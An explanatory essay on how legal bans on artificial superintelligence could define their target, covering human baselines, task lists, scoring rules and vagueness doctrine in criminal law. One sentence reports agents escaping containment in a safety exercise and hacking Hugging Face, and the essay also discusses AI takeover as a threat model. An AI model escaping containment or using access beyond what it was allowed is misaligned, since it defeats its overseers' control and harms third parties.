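# Defining superintelligence precisely enough to prohibit its development

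## What a ban on superintelligence has to specify

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Since October 2025 campaigners and legislators have tried to stop companies from building it, first with a public statement, then with a model treaty, then with bills in Britain and the United States. A ban needs a definition that developers, inspectors and courts can all apply before ASI exists, and there is no agreed definition. In a House of Lords exchange of 26 January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), both the meaning of the word and the feasibility of the technology were still matters of debate.

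### The basic terms

A model is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers produce the weights in a training run, during which computers repeatedly adjust them to improve the outputs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, which includes adjusting an old model as well as building a new one.

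An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, memory and permissions through which it acts. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, given a browser and passwords, work unattended for hours as an agent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) connects the American bill to an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

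Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the usual number format. At that speed, one chip would need about 128 years to train the model, and ten thousand chips would need just under five days. In practice chips run well below their maximum speed, so training takes longer. Training at this scale requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which makes compute much easier for an inspector to detect than intelligence.

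Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across intellectual work without necessarily exceeding it. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before artificial superintelligence (ASI), and they want to halt development before an AGI can take over AI research and speed up progress toward ASI.

### The Statement and the three drafts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its one-sentence demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The statement had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter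 65*.

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI, published the model treaty in November. In it, Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that caps the size of training runs and restricts some research. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

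In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government declined to support the bill the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not think a ban was the right approach but were exploring narrower national-security measures. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 30 November, Burnham urged nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office,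 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September, when it still had no bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. The penalties appear in the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

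| Text | Author and date | Legal status | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Public appeal with no legal force | None |
| The MIRI draft agreement | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Model treaty; no state has adopted it | Pressure on states, such as sanctions and visa bans |
| The UK draft bill | ControlAI; presented by Alex Sobel, September 2026 | Private member's bill without government backing | Up to life imprisonment; for companies, fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
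| The Sanders-Casar bill | Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Proposed legislation, not law | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |

ControlAI's proposed British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment for pursuing automated AI research as for building a superintelligence. If someone is convicted of building one, the court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, training data and hardware, and order them destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence. Sanders and Casar compare their proposed 20-year penalty to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and call the dissolution of a company the "corporate death penalty".

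### The parts of a prohibition

A ban on superintelligence has to specify what it covers, what conduct it prohibits, what the accused must have intended or known (the mental element), what counts as proof, and who decides whether someone has broken it. A motorway speed limit specifies all five. It covers motor vehicles and prohibits driving them above 70 miles an hour, whatever the driver intended or knew. A calibrated camera supplies the proof, and a magistrate decides. None of the five is easy to specify for superintelligence.

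A ban has to specify which systems it covers. The Statement relies on a comparison with humans, while all three drafts refer at least in part to the harm a system could do. Small differences in wording greatly change what is banned. The Sanders-Casar summary covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, which includes systems that only match humans and are usually called AGI. Roll Call described the same bill as a ban on AI that exceeds human cognition. A company that stopped at human level would comply with the ban Roll Call described but would still be liable under the sponsors' summary.

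The proposals also differ in what conduct they prohibit. The Statement covers only development. ControlAI adds deployment, operation and "facilitating" development, but only for activity in the United Kingdom, so a company that worked entirely abroad would commit no offence. Scher and colleagues go furthest, requiring parties to their agreement not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows where the point of no return lies and they want to prevent accidents as well as deliberate attempts.

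ControlAI's mental element for development is intention or reckless disregard of the risk. Deployment and operation require intention, and recklessness is not enough. The clause leaves unclear whether an operator must know that the system is a superintelligence or need only intend to switch it on, which matters because the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The drafts are most inventive about proof, because a prosecutor could not present a superintelligence to a jury as ordinary evidence. ControlAI would have courts presume a substantial risk when someone's work has materially improved certain dangerous AI skills, including hacking and manipulating people. Scher and colleagues would treat unauthorised development that exceeds their limits as aimed at superintelligence. An inspector would then have to establish how much computing a developer had used, but not what the developer intended.

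Finally, a ban has to specify who makes decisions under it. In Britain, a criminal court would try the case. The Home Secretary would write the regulations that specify the dangerous skills, and could suspend a company's work on a reasonable belief that it was breaking the law and adding to the risk. The American bill gives the main role to the new department, with a board of scientific advisers. The treaty would create a technical body whose decisions either the United States or China could veto.

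One part of a ban can make up for weaknesses in another. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No laboratory could safely test for that ability, but developers break the rules by exceeding a numerical limit, so enforcement doesn't depend on the definition. A draft without such a limit needs a definition of superintelligence precise enough to use in a criminal trial.

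### Why criminal law demands precision

People must be able to find out beforehand what could send them to prison, a requirement lawyers call fair notice. A vague offence also lets police and prosecutors decide what counts as a crime, which is the legislature's job. They can then pursue people they dislike and leave others alone for the same behaviour.

In the United States both concerns fall under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the doctrine in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), holding that a criminal law is void if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. It struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay the "current rate" of wages in a locality. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) the Court struck down a California law that required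 people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification, because the law left each police officer to decide what that was.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the present problem. A clause in a federal statute lengthened prison terms for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous that version was. The Court struck down the clause, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did.

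A ban on superintelligence falls between those two positions. Experts can examine the accused company's existing system. But the Sanders-Casar definition also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to show the forbidden capabilities, so a court might have to assess a modified version that nobody had built. Any definition based on an outcome raises a similar difficulty, because the outcome has not happened.

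American courts tolerate some vagueness in laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about shops that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court accepted looser wording in business regulation because firms can study the rules and ask officials for guidance. It also said that a requirement of knowledge or intent can make up for some vagueness. The first point would help the government defend a loosely worded ban, since AI developers are also firms. But the Court tolerated less vagueness where the penalties are criminal, and 20 years in prison is a severe penalty.

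Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, forbids punishing people for an act that was not an offence when they committed it. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that the article also requires offences to be clearly defined, so that people can tell from the wording, with the help of court decisions if necessary, which acts make them liable. This standard leaves some room for loose wording. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too loose. The Court disagreed, partly because people in business can take legal advice about the risks of their trade.

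A large AI company, like the supermarket, can get legal advice, and probably has better lawyers. Its junior engineers are in a weaker position, and they could also be liable, because ControlAI would treat anyone "partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it too. Lawyers would also have less to base their advice on, because no court has ruled on what counts as a superintelligence and the industry has no settled usage of the term. French courts, by contrast, had been deciding for years what counted as a medicine.

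An American court can refuse to enforce a vague statute, but a British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, it must interpret the Act compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights as far as possible. If it can't, it can declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force. Neither country requires mathematical exactness. Ordinary criminal law is full of words like "reasonable" and "dangerous", which work because judges and juries have known cases to reason from.

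### The case for a short demand

Some supporters of a ban would say that a campaign statement does not need this much precision. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls the text "succinct" and says its purpose is to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A petition carries no criminal penalties, so it does not have to give fair notice of what is prohibited. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, went further. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

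It was reasonable for the Statement to leave detailed definitions for later. Legislatures commonly agree on an aim before drafters work out the details, and brevity helped the Statement attract signatories ranging from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A paragraph on FLOP would probably have lost some of them. Scher and colleagues soon supplied more detail in a treaty meant to illustrate how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. It has twenty numbered definitions, though they still leave some matters for later, noting that an annex would have to define "AI chips" more precisely.

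Some drafters change what the Statement asks for as well as adding detail. The Statement calls for a prohibition that can end once its two conditions are met. Scher and colleagues would likewise hold development back until it can proceed safely. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announces a permanent ban, and ControlAI's draft contains no procedure for lifting its prohibition. Someone who signed the Statement in October 2025 for the reason Russell gave could consistently oppose both bills, and we can't tell from the signature count how many signatories would.

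## Which humans a superintelligence must surpass

Definitions of superintelligence usually compare it with people. In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the term widely known, defines it slightly differently, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions specify how an AI must perform relative to humans but leave open what damage it could do.

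The later version drops "the best". This hardly matters for a philosopher, since Bostrom had in mind something far above any human. But a court would have to decide whether a particular system met the definition, and "humans" could set a much lower threshold than "the best human brains".

The Statement on Superintelligence looks stricter, but it is ambiguous too. Its preamble describes the AI companies' goal as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks. This could mean outperforming each person overall. If an AI scores 90 out of 100 in mathematics, law and chess, and the world's best mathematician scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in the other two, the AI outperforms that mathematician overall, and perhaps every other individual, without being the best at mathematics. The more natural reading is that the AI must outperform the best person at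 each task. "All humans" could also mean all humans working together, which is a far higher standard because groups can do things no individual can, such as design an airliner.

### From "match" to "exceed"

The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence either by comparison with humans or by its power to disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar published the "match or exceed" version of the comparison in their 3 September summary, when, as Axios noted, they had not yet released the full text.

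Reporters covering the bill's unveiling on 23 September described the comparison differently. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also used "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, wrote of a system that beats human performance "in most domains or tasks". A court would apply the statutory words rather than these journalists' paraphrases, but none of the three mentions a system that only matches humans, and "most" is a stricter requirement than the summary's "broad range".

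The summary's wording also bans AGI, because researchers define AGI in almost the same words. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in the range of their mental abilities and their skill in using them. Any system that met this definition would also meet the summary's.

Even with "match" removed, the ban could still cover the first AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, but predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. An AI that is average at its weakest tasks and far above average at the rest exceeds the average human in most domains, so Stan's wording would cover it.

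Other parts of the bill could also prohibit an AGI. The bill, now before the Senate as S. 5493, forbids developing a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One of these is the capacity to automate AI research. An AI that matched humans at all intellectual work would match AI researchers at their work, so it would very probably have that capacity.

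### Five candidate baselines

The human baseline is the group of people testers compare the AI against, and the conditions those people work under. *From AGI to ASI* raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves a detailed answer to others. Unlike a technical report, a criminal statute has to answer that question.

The best-known answer is a scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023). As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it, a "competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" AI the 90th and a "virtuoso" AI the 99th. A "superhuman" AI outperforms 100% of humans, and Morris and colleagues reserve the name artificial superintelligence for a system that does so across a wide range of tasks. Because the percentiles refer to skilled adults, they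 would compare an AI's English prose only with that of adults who are fluent in English.

Without that qualification, the median adult is a very low baseline. Most adults can't write software, interpret a chest X-ray or translate from Portuguese, so their median score at these tasks is close to zero, and an AI with any competence exceeds it. A ban with this baseline would cover chatbots already on sale. The Sanders-Casar comparison with unqualified "human" performance could be read this way. Defence lawyers would argue for the best human instead, citing the rule of lenity, under which American courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

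A drafter could choose good professionals as the baseline. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) does this in one of its milestones, which is AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The advantage is that testers can recruit these people, since one professional in ten is at that level or above and a random sample of fifty should include about five. But an AI could reach the milestone while tens of thousands of accountants were still better than it at accounting, and that isn't what the Statement means by outperforming all humans.

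Using the best living expert as the benchmark comes closer to the Statement's meaning, but that person is much harder to find. A random sample of 20 specialists has only an 18% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of the field (1 − 0.99²⁰). Testers would need 299 specialists to raise that chance to 95%, and they would probably still miss the single best person. That person may also be busy, unwilling or unknown.

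Researchers disagree about whether AI has surpassed the best humans even in games like chess and Go, where player rankings should make the comparison easier. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Morris and colleagues rate it as virtuoso, one level below superhuman, while *From AGI to ASI* counts it as superhuman in its single domain. If a law banned superhuman systems and used the second classification, a developer who honestly held the first view could break the law while believing its system was legal.

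People do much difficult intellectual work in teams, which is a reason to compare AI with teams. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat groups of experts in every family of tasks tested and to keep improving itself. A drafter who followed this approach would have to specify the size of the team, since five hundred cryptographers may be harder to beat than five. Adding people helps much more with some problems, such as searching a large codebase for flaws, than with others.

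The highest baseline is all of humanity. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes it as able to perform intellectual feats "that no human or even collection of humans can". Nobody can run this comparison as an experiment. The historical record is a partial substitute, since an AI could solve a problem that a whole profession has failed to solve for decades. But only some fields have such problems, and people might have solved a given one the following year.

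All five baselines assume that AI should be measured against humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this, arguing that human abilities are a collection of specialised skills shaped by evolution and that there is no reason for the best AI to have the same ones. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system acquires important new skills. This objection is a good one against using human level as a research goal, but it has less force against a ban. Supporters of a ban fear that people will lose control to AI, which depends partly on how AI's abilities compare with people's. A law based on the speed of learning would also still need a numerical limit.

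That fear gives some reason to prefer the highest baseline, since a dangerous AI would face governments and armies rather than one clever person. But by the time an AI could outperform all of humanity, it might be too late to enforce a ban. A precautionary ban therefore needs a lower baseline, and its drafters would have to accept that it will sometimes prohibit systems that people could have controlled.

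### One system, five verdicts

Suppose a regulator tests an AI system against humans on 100 unpublished engineering problems, allowing a week for each. The humans may not use AI. The system solves 70 problems. The human scores below are invented, but their pattern is realistic.

| Human baseline | Problems solved | Does the system, with 70, exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 2 | Yes |
| 90th-percentile engineer | 52 | Yes |
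| Best living engineer | 68 | Yes, by 2 |
| Best team of ten | 83 | No |
| All engineers, pooling every correct answer | 96 | No |

The same system counts as a superintelligence in three rows of the table and is legal in two. The closest result, 70 against 68, is the least certain because a different set of 100 problems might easily have reversed it.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* accounts for this kind of uncertainty by dividing the AI's average lead over the humans by the standard error of that lead, which is the standard deviation of the differences on individual tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman at that family of tasks if the result reaches a chosen threshold. The paper suggests 2.

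In the example, the lead over the best engineer is 0.02 of a problem per problem set. If the AI and the engineer succeed and fail independently of each other, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.65. With 100 problems the standard error is 0.065 and the result is about 0.3, far short of 2. To reach 2 with the same lead, the regulator would need about 4,300 problems. At a week each, the best engineer in the world would need more than 80 years to finish them. (The number falls if the two tend to fail on the same problems.)

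With 4,300 problems, though, the system would pass the test for superintelligence while still being only two percentage points better than the engineer. A lead is statistically significant if chance is unlikely to explain it, even if the lead is tiny. In the Statement's description of AI that can "significantly" outperform humans, the word presumably means by a large amount, like Bostrom's "greatly". A statute would have to specify how large the lead must be and how sure the court must be that it is real.

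### Time, money and tools

The time limit on a test can determine whether the AI or the humans score higher. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Current agents can work productively for much longer than those tested, so humans would now need more time to catch up, if they caught up at all. But if a statute didn't specify a time limit, the tester could still influence the result by choosing one.

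Money has a similar effect. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model on one problem and submit the best answer, which may raise the score a lot and cost more than hiring a team of specialists. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* therefore applies the same price caps to the AI and the experts. Without a cap, a prosecutor could keep buying attempts until the system exceeded the baseline, and a developer could run a cheap test and report that the system did not exceed it.

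Testing humans and an AI under identical conditions is not always fair. If both have ten minutes to answer questions about a 600-page contract, the AI will win mainly because it reads faster. For a ban meant to prevent loss of control, it would be more useful to give each side the time, software and reference material it would have in practice. This is harder to standardise, and the parties in a trial would argue about what "in practice" means.

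Existing research would not help a court much. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose models, using a checklist they based on research on measurement. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers and researchers often claim "super-human" performance. Bored or badly paid participants can make an AI look superhuman, which in a criminal trial could send an innocent developer to prison. Participants who have seen similar questions before can make it look ordinary.

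### When the humans use AI too

Many professionals now use AI for much of their work, so a drafter has to decide whether the people in the baseline may use it. If they may use the system being tested, they can copy its answers whenever those are better than their own. A person who always knew when to do this would never score lower than the system, so no system could exceed the baseline. Real people are worse at this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The test result would therefore depend partly on how well the participants judged the system's answers.

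Letting people use only older, permitted systems creates a different problem, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a law bans any AI that beats assisted professionals by ten points, and a developer releases a model that beats them by nine. The professionals adopt it and their scores rise by nine points, so the next model can score nine points higher still. After five such releases, all legal, the newest model is 45 points above the original baseline.

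A statute could prevent this by excluding all AI released after a fixed date. But professionals who have used AI throughout their careers may be out of practice without it, and would set a lower baseline than their predecessors. The regulator could instead test unaided experts once, soon after the law passed, and compare every later system with their scores. It would have to keep the test problems secret for years, and the scores would cover only the tasks someone had thought to include.

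## How many tasks it must master when abilities are uneven

A definition that compares AI with people must also specify which tasks to compare them on. The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" comes from the preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, while the demand itself uses only the word "superintelligence". Hardin's press release announcing the Statement uses a weaker phrase, warning that AI could soon surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks". A drafter would have to choose between "most" and "essentially all" and, if choosing the latter, specify how many failures "essentially" allows.

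### Famous conjectures and coffee mugs

The choice matters because AI's abilities are very uneven. In 2026 AI helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites that progress and a reported formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. It contrasts such work with questions such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies got the mug question wrong.

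Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the mistake would look absurd to an ordinary person. The final test has 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

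The same five models scored lower, averaging 85.8%, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Occasional slips could explain much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

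If a law used this test and set the threshold at 95% of tasks, all five models would meet it on their single-try scores, but none would meet it on consistency. The law would therefore need to specify how to count failures as well as the threshold.

The test overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, because its designers looked for questions that models had gotten wrong. A company accused of building a superintelligence could likewise pay people to search for simple questions its model gets wrong, then show the jury the fifty worst answers. The prosecution's best response would be that people fail easy questions too. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%.

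### What counts as one task

There is no natural way to count cognitive tasks. Translation could be one task or thousands, one for each pair of languages. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks and an AI beats people at 90 of them, including translation. If the regulator splits translation into 50 language pairs and the AI beats people at them all, the share of tasks it wins rises to 93%. If the regulator instead splits one of the failed tasks, such as reading images, into 50 kinds of image and the AI fails at them all, the same AI's share falls to 60%.

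A long list also makes a perfect score unlikely. An AI with a 99.9% chance of succeeding at each task has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000.

A system will fail some tasks only because the test is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked answers from six physics benchmarks and found that 63% of the apparent errors they checked came from faults in the benchmarks, such as wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions. "Essentially all" therefore has to allow at least as many failures as there are mistakes in the test. Otherwise, a developer could escape the prohibition because of those mistakes.

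### The ten-domain list

*A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems in ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of psychological research. The theory groups mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. Three of the domains concern memory: holding information in mind, storing it for the long term and retrieving it later. The others are mathematics, literacy, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means that an AI matches a well-educated adult.

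*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that such a list stops a developer from claiming success by choosing the domains its system is good at, because theory fixes the domains beforehand. A ban would also need domains fixed in advance, because prosecutors would want to choose the system's best domains and developers would now want to choose its worst.

But the theory does not determine which abilities should be on the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, from which the designers dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but keeps only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. An AI with perfect reasoning but no body would score 50%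 on that scale, whereas lacking a body would barely lower its score on the ten-domain scale.

The published scores were 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the name of someone it met yesterday. Researchers were still using these scores in November 2026, when they were badly out of date.

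GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, a component of visual processing. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects in images, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that required judging a distance, it scored 85.6%, compared with 71.3% for people. These comparisons are rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. SimpleBench's website used to state that people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that sentence is now crossed out. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores 162.5. This index shows overall progress but not which weaknesses remain.

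Progress on memory is harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. But that memory lasted only for the length of a test, and the ten-domain list requires memory that lasts for days.

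Even with current scores, the scale could not identify a superintelligence because it stops at 100%. An AI that matched a well-educated adult in every domain would get the same score as one that far surpassed every living expert. The scale also leaves out specialised skills such as hacking. A drafter could keep the domains but would need harder tests and a different scale.

### Four ways to combine the scores

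Given a list of tasks, a law can combine the results in at least four ways. It can require the AI to beat people at every task, at a fixed share of tasks, on a weighted average, or at a few decisive abilities. The table applies these rules to five invented systems. Each ability has a score out of 100 and a human baseline of 70. "Yes" means the system counts as a superintelligence under that rule.

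| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98 | 75 | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Hacking | 97 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| Persuasion | 96 | 75 | 60 | 95 | 75 |
| Long-term planning | 95 | 75 | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| Reading images | 90 | 75 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Judging music | 60 | 75 | 100 | 30 | 75 |
| **Every ability above 70** | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **At least five of the six above 70** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
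| **Equal-weight average of 80 or more** | Yes (89) | No (71) | Yes (88) | No (71) | No (75) |
| **Hacking, persuasion and planning all above 70** | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each rule bans a different set of systems. The every-ability rule bans only E, which is slightly better than people at everything, and permits A, which is far better than people at everything except judging music. Few people worried about losing control to AI would prefer A to E.

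B and D have the same average, but B is a mediocre all-rounder, while D is skilled at hacking and manipulation but bad at reading images. If hacking, persuasion and planning instead counted for 25% each and the other three abilities shared the rest, D's average would rise to 83 and B's would fall to 69. That change in weights alone would make D illegal. *A Definition of AGI* describes its own equal weights as one reasonable choice among many.

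An average also lets strengths hide weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average of n scores, s₁ to sₙ, with a formula that has an adjustable exponent, p:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further, and in the limit only the lowest score matters, which amounts to the every-ability rule. Fourati averages the results for values of p between −1 and 1, and GPT-5's score drops from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure is one point higher than the published total.)

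Small technical choices have large effects on the score. When p is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing GPT-5's zero for memory with a tiny positive number, which gives a score of 16%. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39%, and a court has to choose one of the two figures.

### A weakness worth keeping

Fourati's measure penalises gaps in ability to stop people from overstating how general an AI is. Under a ban, developers would want to understate it, so the penalty would give them a reason to leave a gap, which they could do by not training one ability. An AI that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage has an ordinary average of 90%. The strictest version of the measure counts only the lowest score, so a ban based on it would permit this AI however well it could hack or plan.

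Defenders of the strict rule can reply that some gaps make an AI less dangerous. For example, an AI that forgot its plans every day would struggle to take over a government. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and describes an AI with a 90% score and no long-term memory as having a form of amnesia. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) likewise doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent.

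This reply works well for memory but poorly for music. Other software can also often make up for a missing ability, as Reynolds notes of models that rely on large amounts of stored text instead of memory. The Sanders-Casar clause on systems that someone could "easily" modify partly deals with this. If an engineer could add a working memory store in an afternoon, the lack of memory would not exempt the system. The clause doesn't help when the missing ability is hard to add and irrelevant to the danger.

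### A range broad enough for today's chatbots

The Sanders-Casar bill has the opposite problem, because Sanders and Casar's summary does not specify how many domains make up a "broad range", or which ones. A prosecutor could count mathematics, essay writing, general knowledge, translation and programming as a broad range. Measured against a well-educated adult, GPT-5 already had full marks in two of the ten domains and nine out of ten in a third.

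Developers of current models would be easier to prosecute. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on what would count as the arrival of AGI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The defence would point to two lower scores from the article, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that resembles office work. These are given without human scores, so they don't show that people would do better. The prosecution could also quote OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said of AGI when the model came out, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

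The best answer to this objection is that courts do not read definitions in isolation. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and letterbox. The law's definition was broad enough to cover what she did, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily call that a chemical weapon. A court could likewise refuse to apply a broad definition of superintelligence to a chatbot that miscounts mugs, because few people would ordinarily call it a superintelligence.

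That argument might well win on appeal, but a company needs to know whether the ban applies before it releases a product. The word "match" also weakens the argument, because it suggests that Congress meant to include systems no better than people. Naming ten domains and requiring, say, nine of them would give much clearer notice. It would also bring back the incentive for developers to keep weaknesses in their systems, although a system would now need to fall short in two domains to stay outside the definition.

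With a short list of decisive abilities, a developer gains nothing by leaving its system bad at music. But the short list also bans D, which is worse than people at half the abilities in the table. If D is as dangerous as A, banning it makes sense because of what it could do to people, not because of how many tasks it has mastered. The drafter would then have to justify each ability on the list by the damage it makes possible.

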